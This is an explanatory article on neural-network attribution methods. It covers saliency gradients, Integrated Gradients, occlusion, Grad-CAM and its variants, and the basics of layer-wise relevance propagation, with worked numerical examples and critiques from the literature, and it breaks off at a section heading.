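# Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and other gradient-based attribution methods: how they work, how they serve as baselines, and what they show about reinforcement learning policies

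## What does an attribution method explain?

An attribution method scores each part of an input for its contribution to one chosen output of a neural network. When the input is an image, the parts are pixels, and researchers usually draw the scores over the image as a heatmap, which many papers call a saliency map. Heatmaps for large image classifiers date from 2013. Researchers have since drawn them for text, retinal scans, molecules, and agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning to act by trial and reward).

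Two methods are common in this literature. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer of an image network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output among its inputs by working backwards one layer at a time. Both are easier to understand after some simpler methods, which have most of the same problems.

### From pixels to a score

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases, and puts every result through a simple nonlinear function. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole chain as

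f(x) = Wᵐ φ(Wᵐ⁻¹ φ(… φ(W¹x + b¹) …) + bᵐ⁻¹) + bᵐ

Here x is the input, W and b are the weights and biases set by training, and φ is the nonlinear function. The usual φ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A ReLU is "off" when its input is negative.

Image networks mostly use convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and records the response at each position. The grid of responses from one filter, after the ReLU, is a feature map. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies a network that takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels in its first layer. Between some layers, the network keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood (max pooling), so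 the maps shrink. The fifth convolutional layer ends with 256 feature maps of 6 by 6. Maps in the second layer respond to corners and edges, and maps in the fifth respond to whole objects such as keyboards and dogs. The fifth-layer maps are coarse, but they keep the layout of the image, which Grad-CAM depends on.

The last layers turn those 9,216 numbers into one score S per class. A softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by dividing exp(S) for each class by the sum of exp(S) over all classes. Attribution normally starts from the score before the softmax. The target score is whichever number the method is explaining.

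There are two reasons for stopping before the softmax. First, a class probability can go up just because the scores of other classes go down. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw score for this reason when generating images to maximise a class. Second, squashing functions reduce the credit an input gets when other inputs are also large. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of applying a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, to the sum x₁ + x₂. Raising x₁ from 0 to 100 while x₂ stays at 0 moves the output from 0.5 to almost exactly 1, and x₁ gets credit for the whole 0.5. If x₂ is also raised to 100, the output barely changes, so each input gets 0.25, even though x₁ is the same as before. Before the sigmoid, x₁ contributes 100 in both cases.

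### The first heatmaps

Backpropagation computes the derivatives needed to train a network. It starts at the output and works back through the layers, multiplying by the local derivative at each step and adding the results wherever several paths meet. It can also compute the derivative of one target score with respect to every input value. A ReLU has derivative 1 when its input is positive and 0 when its input is negative, so it either passes the gradient back unchanged or blocks it.

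A network with two inputs and three ReLUs is enough to see this:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁), S = 3h₁ − h₂ + 5h₃

At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the hidden values are 1, 2 and 0, and S = 1. In the backward pass, the signals arriving at the three ReLUs are 3, −1 and 5. The third ReLU is off, so it passes back 0 instead of 5. The derivative of S with respect to x₁ is 3·2 − 1·1 = 5, and with respect to x₂ it is 3·(−1) − 1·1 = −4. Computing both took one forward pass and one backward pass, and an image with 150,000 input values would need the same number of passes.

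In December 2013 Simonyan and colleagues drew these derivatives as heatmaps, giving each pixel the largest absolute derivative across its three colour channels. They reasoned that where the derivative is large, a small change to the pixel affects the score a lot, and that such pixels probably lie on the object. To test this, they used the heatmaps to cut objects out of images and entered the results in the localisation contest of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. Their error rate of 46.4% was respectable for a network trained only on labels, without object positions; the winner's was 29.9%.

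Zeiler and Fergus had published a different backward procedure, deconvolution, a month earlier. They wanted to know which pattern in an image excites a given feature map, so they ran the network's operations in reverse, from the feature map down to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is almost the same computation as the gradient. The two differ at the ReLUs. Backpropagation blocks the signal where the ReLU was off in the forward pass, while deconvolution ignores the forward pass and blocks any signal that is itself negative. A year later Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, applied both blocks at once and called the result Guided Backpropagation. On the toy network the three rules give:

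| Rule | Signal let through at h₁, h₂, h₃ | Result for x₁ | Result for x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 3, −1, 0 | 5 | −4 |
| Deconvolution | 3, 0, 5 | −4 | 2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 3, 0, 0 | 6 | −3 |

Only the first row is a derivative of S. Guided Backpropagation drops the path through h₂. That path lowers the score, so the method omits part of the evidence against the class, but it is popular mainly because it produces much sharper pictures.

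Plain gradient heatmaps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that the derivative itself jumps around at very small scales. They moved from one image to another so close by that a person cannot tell them apart, with the classification correct all the way, and the derivatives for a single pixel still swung widely. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes the heatmap, repeats this n times and averages:

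SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

where M is the ordinary gradient heatmap and the noise is Gaussian. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best, and beyond about 50 samples the picture hardly changed. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces some of the speckle that remains to samples in which the noise pushes pixels outside their valid range.

Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they judged these results by eye. They also left open the possibility that the speckle reflects scattered pixels that do matter to the network. A cleaner heatmap is therefore not necessarily more faithful, where faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution matches what the network computes.

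### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient measures how the score would change if an input changed slightly. Someone looking at a heatmap often wants to know instead how much the input contributed to the score the network gave. These two quantities differ even for the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses two investments as an example. The capital after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar adds almost ten times as much to the final capital if it goes into the second. But the first investment supplied $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000, which reverses the ranking. (The paper prints the $10,000 as 1,000,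 which must be a slip, since its total requires 10,000.) The gradient is therefore the right measure for deciding where to put the next dollar, but explaining where the money came from requires multiplying each gradient by the amount invested.

Gradient × input multiplies each input value by its derivative. This attribution is exact for a linear model, and Ancona and colleagues prove that every contribution method they studied gives the same attributions for such a model. Any disagreement between those methods therefore comes from the nonlinearity of real networks.

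In a nonlinear network, gradient × input only estimates how much the score would drop if an input went to zero, based on the slope at the current input. If black is encoded as 0, a black pixel always scores zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that the heatmap therefore can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

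A slope can be zero at an input that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2, the output is 1, and all of it is due to x, since f(0) = 0. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so gradient × input is also 0. This is called saturation, where the input has already had its full effect and small changes to it no longer change the output.

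Their repair is to look at the slope along the way as well as at the end. Choose a reference input x′ that stands for "feature absent", for instance a black image. Move in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x, average the gradient along the line, and multiply by the distance each feature has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In this formula for Integrated Gradients, F is the target score, i is the index of an input feature, and α runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the actual input. In the example, x′ = 0 and the point on the line is 2α. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the average slope is ½ and the attribution is 2 · ½ = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0).

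Integrated Gradients always satisfies completeness, so the attributions add up to the score at the input minus the score at the reference input. In practice, one approximates the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points, and completeness provides a way to check the result. In the example, the sum is 0.8 with 5 points and 0.96 with 25. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model.

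Completeness supplies only one equation for an image's thousands of pixels, so infinitely many attributions satisfy it, as Wang and colleagues note. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of two numbers. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with zeros as the reference input, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the whole line from the reference to the input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, gives each number half, because it switches features on one at a time and averages over every order. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

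They did argue that Integrated Gradients is the only method in its family that satisfies a short list of axioms. Others later published counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) re-established the result using four different sets of axioms. These results are a reason to use Integrated Gradients only if one already accepts the axioms.

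### Occlusion

Perturbation methods test most directly whether a feature matters, by changing parts of the input and measuring how the output changes, without using gradients. The simplest is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over an image and recorded the network's probability for the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" fall sharply, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

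One-feature occlusion defines the attribution of feature i as S(x) minus S(x with xᵢ set to zero). On the investment example this gives $105,000 and $10,000 again, but on the toy network it disagrees with the gradient methods. Setting x₁ to 0 switches h₃ on and raises S from 1 to 4, so occlusion gives x₁ a score of −3, while gradient × input gives it +5. Integrated Gradients from a zero reference also gives +5, since h₃ stays off when both inputs shrink together. Neither score is a mistake, because occlusion measures the effect of removing x₁ while x₂ stays in place, and Integrated Gradients varies both inputs at once.

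Occlusion can also fail when a network's output saturates. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network whose output stops increasing once the sum of two inputs reaches 1. When both inputs equal 1, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. The gradient is also zero for both inputs, while Integrated Gradients gives each a score of ½.

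Occlusion takes a lot of computation in practice because every covered patch needs its own forward pass. For a 224 by 224 image, covering one pixel at a time takes 50,176 forward passes on top of the original one. A gradient heatmap takes one forward and one backward pass, SmoothGrad about 50 of each, and Integrated Gradients typically 20 to 300. Larger patches reduce the number of passes, and 16 by 16 pixel squares without overlap need only 196. But Ancona and colleagues show that the heatmap changes with the patch size, and in their example it concentrates on the main subject only when the patches are large. A grey square also makes the image unlike anything in the training data, so the square itself may cause some of the drop in score.

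### Two meanings of "baseline"

"Baseline" has two standard meanings in work on attribution, and papers often use both. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for the black image in their method, while Smilkov and colleagues use "baseline methods" for the older techniques they compare with SmoothGrad. From here on, *reference input* means the blank, blurred or average input that represents the absence of a feature, and *baseline* means only an established method that a new one is compared against.

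The attribution depends on the choice of reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that has no recognisable content and gets a score near zero from the model, such as a black image for object recognition or all-zero word vectors for text. With a black reference image, black pixels get no credit because they do not differ from the reference. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje use the background frequencies of the four letters as the reference. Gradient × input implicitly uses a reference of all zeros.

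### One score, one input

Every method above takes one target score and one input. Change the target score and the heatmap should change too: in a photograph of a monkey and a spoon, the heatmap for "monkey" ought to fall on the monkey and the heatmap for "spoon" on the spoon. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, call such explanations local, as opposed to global explanations of how a model makes decisions in general. (Ancona and colleagues use the same two words for another distinction, with the gradient as "local" and gradient × input as "global".)

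An attribution for one prediction doesn't establish a general rule about how the network behaves. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. For "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?" the network predicted a yes/no answer, and a good part of the attribution went to the word "charles". They took this as a sign that the network uses "charles" as a trigger for yes/no questions. It may well do so, but to establish that, one would have to put the name into questions of other types and see whether the prediction changes.

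## How does Grad-CAM turn gradients into a heatmap?

Simonyan and colleagues' heatmaps follow the gradient back to the pixels, while Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) stops at the last convolutional layer. The feature maps there keep the layout of the image, so adding them up with suitable weights shows roughly where the evidence for a class lies. Grad-CAM's main step is choosing these weights, which it computes from the gradient.

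### Class activation mapping

In some networks the right weights already exist. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that end very simply. After the last convolutional layer, the network replaces each feature map by its average, which is called global average pooling, and a single layer of weights turns these averages into class scores. Write Aᵏ for the k-th feature map, Z for the number of cells in it, and wₖ for the weight that connects map k to the class in question. Leaving out the bias, the score is

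S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ

The two sums can trade places:

S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ( Σₖ wₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ )

The part in brackets is one number for each position (i, j). The grid of these numbers is the class activation map, or CAM. Its average is exactly the class score, so for these networks CAM splits the score among positions without approximation. The grid becomes a heatmap when enlarged to the size of the image.

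CAM can't be applied directly to many popular networks because they end differently. AlexNet and VGG-16, two standard image classifiers of the time, have several fully connected layers after the convolutions, where CAM has no weights to use. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a pooled ending and retrained the networks. CAM therefore explains a modified network, which is usually slightly less accurate than the original. The share of images misclassified rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two more convolutional layers to AlexNet brought its error down to 44.9%.

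### The steps of Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for retraining by taking the weights from gradients. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and pick a target score y, usually a class score before the softmax.
2. Backpropagate from y to the last convolutional layer. This gives a derivative ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ for every cell of every feature map.
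3. Average the derivatives over each map to get one weight per map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ
4. Add up the maps with these weights and set negative cells to zero: L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )
5. Enlarge L to the size of the image by interpolation, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

On a network with global average pooling, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, apart from the ReLU. Every cell of map k is multiplied by wₖ/Z in the score, so every derivative in that map equals wₖ/Z, and so does their average. The factor 1/Z is the same for all maps, so rescaling removes it. On other networks, the derivatives differ from cell to cell, and the average is only an approximation. Selvaraju and colleagues describe αₖ as a partial linearisation of the part of the network above the chosen layer.

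Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and it works for any output that depends smoothly on the feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about pictures, using the question "What color is the firehydrant?" The heatmap for the answer "red" fell on the red lower part of the hydrant, and the one for "yellow" fell on the yellow cap. Other researchers later applied Grad-CAM to the action scores of trained agents and, with some changes, to vision transformers.

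The last step rescales the map so that its brightest cell is always 1, so a bright, well-placed heatmap doesn't show that the network gives the class a high probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "tiger cat" fell to 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, but the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise.

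### The choice of layer

Selvaraju and colleagues expected the last convolutional layer to be the best compromise between spatial detail and class-specific features. Earlier layers have finer maps, but these respond to local features such as edges, which many classes share. The later, fully connected layers lose the layout of the image. As the researchers expected, localisation in their AlexNet and VGG-16 heatmaps got progressively worse in shallower layers.

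Grad-CAM heatmaps have low resolution. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has maps of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a 16 by 16 pixel square of a 224 by 224 pixel image. The smooth outline of a Grad-CAM blob comes from interpolation between these cells. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the heatmaps to train a segmentation network, it missed the bicycles in one photograph, and they suspected that the grid was too coarse for such thin objects. The uncertainty about location is larger than one square, because each cell in a deep layer depends on a patch of the image much bigger than the square it covers in the heatmap.

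Zhou and colleagues had already seen that coarser maps localise worse. They removed the later layers of GoogLeNet, another classifier, so that its final maps were 14 by 14 instead of 7 by 7. The localisation error fell from 60.09% to 56.40%, even though classification got worse. They had also added a new convolutional layer and retrained, so the finer grid may not account for the whole improvement.

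### What the ReLU removes

A cell of the weighted sum is negative when the features active there lower the target score on balance. Selvaraju and colleagues reason that such cells probably belong to other classes, so they set them to zero with a ReLU. Removing the ReLU raised their localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98%.

Because the ReLU comes after the sum, evidence for and against the class can cancel within a cell. A dark cell may therefore be irrelevant, contain evidence against the class, or contain strong evidence on both sides. Flipping the sign of all the gradients and repeating the procedure highlights the cells where the sum was negative, which the ReLU had set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues call this map a counterfactual explanation, because removing what it highlights should make the network more confident in the target class.

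### Guided Grad-CAM

A 14 by 14 grid can show that the evidence for "tiger cat" lies on the cat, but it is too coarse to show whether the stripes matter. Guided Backpropagation draws the stripes sharply, but in a photograph with a cat and a boxer dog it produces nearly the same picture for both classes.

Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it pixel by pixel with the Guided Backpropagation map. The Grad-CAM map is near zero on the dog, so the product removes the dog and keeps the cat's stripes, ears and eyes. All the fine detail comes from Guided Backpropagation, which is not a derivative of the score. Guided Grad-CAM later failed tests that randomise the network's weights.

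### Where averaging goes wrong

Taking one average per map assumes that a feature counts the same wherever it appears in the image. A small example with two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells shows what happens when it doesn't:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A¹, activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A¹, gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| A², activation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
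| A², gradient | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Gradient × activation, summed over maps | 4 | 0.4 | 0 | −2.4 |

The average gradient is (1 − 0.6)/4 = 0.1 for A¹ and 0.2 for A². With these weights, Grad-CAM gives three of the cells a value of 0.4, so they are equally bright in the heatmap. If each activation is multiplied by its own gradient instead, the top left cell contributes ten times as much as the top right one, and the bottom right cell contributes −2.4.

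To see which picture is right, suppose a single layer of weights with no bias computes the score from these maps. The gradients are then the weights, and the score is 4 − 2.4 + 0.4 = 2. Setting the bottom right cell to zero would raise the score to 4.4. That cell therefore cuts the score by more than half, yet Grad-CAM highlights it as evidence for the class.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this defect and proposed to leave out the averaging:

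HiResCAM = Σₖ (∂y/∂Aᵏ) ⊙ Aᵏ

The symbol ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication, so HiResCAM is gradient × input with the last feature maps in place of the input. If a single fully connected layer follows these maps, the cells of a HiResCAM map add up to the class score minus the bias. Draelos and Carin use this to prove that the map highlights exactly the locations that raised the score.

The proof does not cover networks with several fully connected layers after the convolutions, such as VGG-16, so neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to show the locations those networks used. If a network ends in global average pooling, as ResNets and DenseNets do, all the gradients within a feature map are equal. Averaging them then changes nothing, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical heatmaps. To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without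 the pooling. They then measured how far each heatmap lay from the locations the network had used. HiResCAM's distance was zero in every class, but only because the proof equates those locations with the HiResCAM map. The measurements for Grad-CAM do show that its heatmaps differ from HiResCAM's on real photographs.

The disagreement can matter in practice. In chest scans, Draelos and Carin found cases where HiResCAM placed the evidence for a lung abnormality in the lungs and Grad-CAM placed it on the heart and the body wall. A doctor looking at the Grad-CAM heatmap would conclude that the network had learned to use the wrong parts of the body. Draelos and Carin also prove that HiResCAM and Grad-CAM are two different generalisations of CAM. *Through the Static* (2025), which applies HiResCAM to malware converted into images, instead calls it a more general version of Grad-CAM.

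### Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Score-CAM

Averaging also penalises small features. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of three 80-cell feature maps that respond to different parts of an object. The maps are active in 15, 4 and 2 cells, and the gradient is 1 in every active cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part almost vanishes from the heatmap. According to the paper, this is why Grad-CAM tends to miss some of the dogs in photographs of several, and often covers only part of a single object.

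Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average by

wₖ = Σᵢⱼ βᵏᵢⱼ · ReLU(∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ)

The coefficients β compensate for differences in size. In the example, values of 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2 would give all three maps a weight of 1. For real networks, Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive a formula for β from second and third derivatives of the score. They tested it by multiplying each image by its heatmap, so that only the highlighted regions stayed visible, and giving the result back to the network. On ImageNet, the network's confidence fell by 36.84% on average with Grad-CAM++ and by 46.56% with Grad-CAM. This measure favours heatmaps that cover more of the picture, because a heatmap with the value 1 everywhere would leave the image unchanged and score a perfect 0%.

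Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found errors in the derivation. It treats the β as constants while differentiating, although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides and concluding that α = 2x, when the answer is α = x. They also simplified the formula that most software uses to

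β = 1 / (2 + g · ΣA)

where g is the gradient at the cell and ΣA is the sum of the activations in the map. In VGG-16 the second term is usually tiny. For one sample image, nearly all the β lay between 0.48 and 0.53, and over 10,000 images they again clustered around ½, with a few outliers beyond a million in size where the denominator came close to zero.

If every β is about ½, Grad-CAM++ does little more than drop the negative gradients before averaging. It also can't do what it was designed for, because with β = ½ throughout, the three maps in its inventors' example get weights of 7.5, 2 and 1, the same 15 : 4 : 2 ratio that Grad-CAM gave them. Lerma and Lucas suggest that the better test results come from dropping the negative gradients, and note that the results in the Grad-CAM++ paper get much worse without that step. They also found software that drops negative gradients but is still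 called Grad-CAM, so two programs may draw different heatmaps under the same name. Surveys still repeat the original account. For example, *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), on object detection, credits the "refined weighting mechanism" of Grad-CAM++ with finding several instances of an object.

LayerCAM addresses the coarse grid by giving each cell its own weight, which is the gradient at that cell if it is positive and zero otherwise. Because the weights are local, LayerCAM also gives usable maps in earlier layers, where the grid is finer, and one can combine maps from several layers. It differs from HiResCAM when features contribute to a cell with opposite signs. If one feature contributes +3 and another −5, HiResCAM gives the cell −2 and LayerCAM gives it 3.

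Score-CAM does not use gradients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, argue that gradients can vanish through saturation and that a large weight does not guarantee a large effect. They took three feature maps from one image and, for each map, kept only the region it highlights visible. The map with the largest Grad-CAM weight raised the target score the least. Score-CAM therefore measures each map's effect directly. It enlarges the map to the size of the image, scales its values to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it and records the target score. A softmax over these scores gives the weights. This takes one forward pass per feature map, or 512 for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16.

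On 2,000 ImageNet images, the average drop in confidence was 31.5% for Score-CAM, 45.5% for Grad-CAM++ and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. Wang, Wang and colleagues blanked out half of each image for every method. This reduced the advantage of heatmaps that cover more of the image, and Grad-CAM++'s lead over Grad-CAM shrank from ten points to two. But the test still favors heatmaps that preserve the score when used as a mask, and Score-CAM sets its weights by the same criterion, so some of its lead comes from this overlap.

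Working through the 2 by 2 example shows which variants repair the faulty cell (values before rescaling; the bottom left cell is 0 throughout):

| Method | Top left | Top right | Bottom right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Grad-CAM, positive gradients only | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| LayerCAM | 4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| HiResCAM, after a ReLU | 4 | 0.4 | 0 |

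Any method with a single weight per map applies the same weight to both active cells of A¹. This includes Score-CAM, although we can't compute its values here without the rest of the network. Dropping the negative gradients makes the problem worse because it removes the −0.6, which was the only sign that anything was wrong.

### The original tests

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM in several ways, and later papers often cite the results as evidence that it is faithful. The figures here come from the 2016 version of the full paper.

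The Grad-CAM paper tested localisation on the ImageNet challenge. For each predicted class, the predicted box enclosed the largest connected region of heatmap cells above 15% of the maximum. With VGG-16, the error for the top prediction was 56.51% for Grad-CAM, 57.20% for CAM and 61.12% for plain gradients. An image counts as correct only if both the class and the box are right, and CAM's retrained network classified worse, with an error of 33.40% against 30.38%. These figures imply that, among correctly classified images, CAM placed the box correctly about 64% of the time and Grad-CAM about 62%. CAM had the lower localisation error when the challenge allowed five guesses. Grad-CAM's advantage over CAM therefore comes from leaving the classifier unchanged rather than from placing heatmaps more accurately.

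This test measures whether a heatmap covers the labelled object. A network may use something else, such as the rails to recognise a train, and then a faithful heatmap ought to fall on the rails and fail the test. Draelos and Carin make this argument and have numbers to go with it. On their ResNet variant, where HiResCAM is provably exact, Grad-CAM still overlapped better with the true outlines of the objects, at 31.8% against 29.1%. Crowd workers found the Grad-CAM maps more focused on the object in most classes. Selvaraju and colleagues had a similar result in their own appendix. When they replaced every gradient by its absolute value, so that evidence against a class counted as evidence for it, the localisation error fell from 59.65% to 58.19%. (These two figures come from a simpler test setting than the 56.51%.)

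In the first user study, 43 crowd workers saw heatmaps for photographs that contained two kinds of object, and had to name the object each heatmap was for. They were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and in 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), in a short workshop paper also called *Grad-CAM*, say that the workers chose between the two categories in the photograph, so guessing would give 50%. Guided Backpropagation thus gave the workers no useful information about the class, while Guided Grad-CAM gave them some. A method could do well in this study by detecting objects, even if its heatmaps didn't reflect how the network reached its score.

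In a second study, 54 workers compared heatmaps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, on images that both networks had classified correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive scores favoured VGG-16, the average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation produced most of this effect even though it had failed to distinguish between classes, so workers may have been responding to how tidy the pictures looked.

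Only one of the tests measured faithfulness. On 2,510 images, Selvaraju and colleagues compared each heatmap with one made by occlusion. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, on a scale where 1 means two maps rank all regions in the same order. They concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful than all existing methods. The ranking supports this to the extent that occlusion is a good reference, but a correlation of 0.254 is low. Either Grad-CAM misses much of what affects the score or occlusion maps are a poor guide to it, and the test doesn't show which.

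In the last experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find a bias in a classifier. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, with 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The model did well on further pictures from the search engine but got only 82% right on the test images. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, and in the training data 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures the same, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose to 90%, and Grad-CAM highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves instead.

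The researchers acted on the heatmap and the network improved, which is better evidence than the heatmap alone that the first network relied on gender. It is weaker evidence of how much Grad-CAM contributed, because anyone who had counted the men and women in the training pictures would have tried the same fix.

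## How does layer-wise relevance propagation divide a prediction among the inputs?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target score, divides it among the neurons of the layer below, and repeats this down to the pixels. The share that a neuron or pixel gets is its relevance, which is positive for pixels that support the class and negative for pixels that count against it. If the target score is 2, the relevance of all the pixels should add up to 2. LRP can therefore show how much of the class score a region accounts for, whereas a Grad-CAM heatmap can't because its brightest cell is always 1.

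### Constraints instead of an algorithm

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method for neural networks and for the older bag-of-words classifiers, which count small visual patterns in an image. At the output layer, the target neuron gets its own score as relevance and every other output gets zero. Each neuron then sends messages to the neurons that feed it. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from above, and the messages it sends down must add up to that relevance. The total therefore stays the same at every layer:

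S = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = total relevance of the pixels

In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) compare this property, called conservation, to Kirchhoff's law for electrical circuits, under which all the current flowing into a junction must flow out again.

Conservation does not determine how a neuron splits its relevance. Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints, and note that different algorithms with different results can satisfy them. In their example of a meaningless split that still conserves relevance, each input to a linear classifier gets a share of the score in proportion to the absolute size of its contribution. If one input contributes 5 and the other −3, the score is 2 and the inputs get 1.25 and 0.75. These shares add up to 2, but the second input looks like evidence for the class even though it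 lowered the score by 3. A sensible split would be 5 and −3. The formula gives every input the same sign as the prediction, regardless of the sign of its contribution.

So the name "LRP" on a heatmap says little without the propagation rule, which is the formula for the split.

### The basic rule

Write aᵢ for the activation of neuron i and wᵢⱼ for the weight from i to neuron j in the next layer. Neuron i contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j, and the sum of all these contributions plus the bias bⱼ is zⱼ, the value that enters the ReLU. The basic rule, which many papers call LRP-0, splits relevance in proportion to the contributions:

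Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

If a contribution has the opposite sign to zⱼ, the relevance changes sign on its way down.

A small network without biases shows the rule at work. The inputs are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3, h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) = 1, S = h₁ − h₂ = 2

1. The output has relevance 2. Its contributions are 3 from h₁ and −1 from h₂, so h₁ gets 3 and h₂ gets −1.
2. The inputs contribute 1 and 2 to h₁. Its relevance of 3 splits into 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.
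3. The inputs contribute 2 and −1 to h₂. Its relevance of −1 splits into −2 for x₁ and +1 for x₂.
4. Adding up the messages gives −1 for x₁ and 3 for x₂.

The total is 2, as it should be. Under LRP-0, x₁ counts as evidence against the class because it raises h₂, which lowers the score, more than it raises h₁. Gradient × input gives the same numbers. The derivative of S is 1 − 2 = −1 with respect to x₁ and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 with respect to x₂, and multiplying these by the inputs gives −1 and 3.

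### The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules

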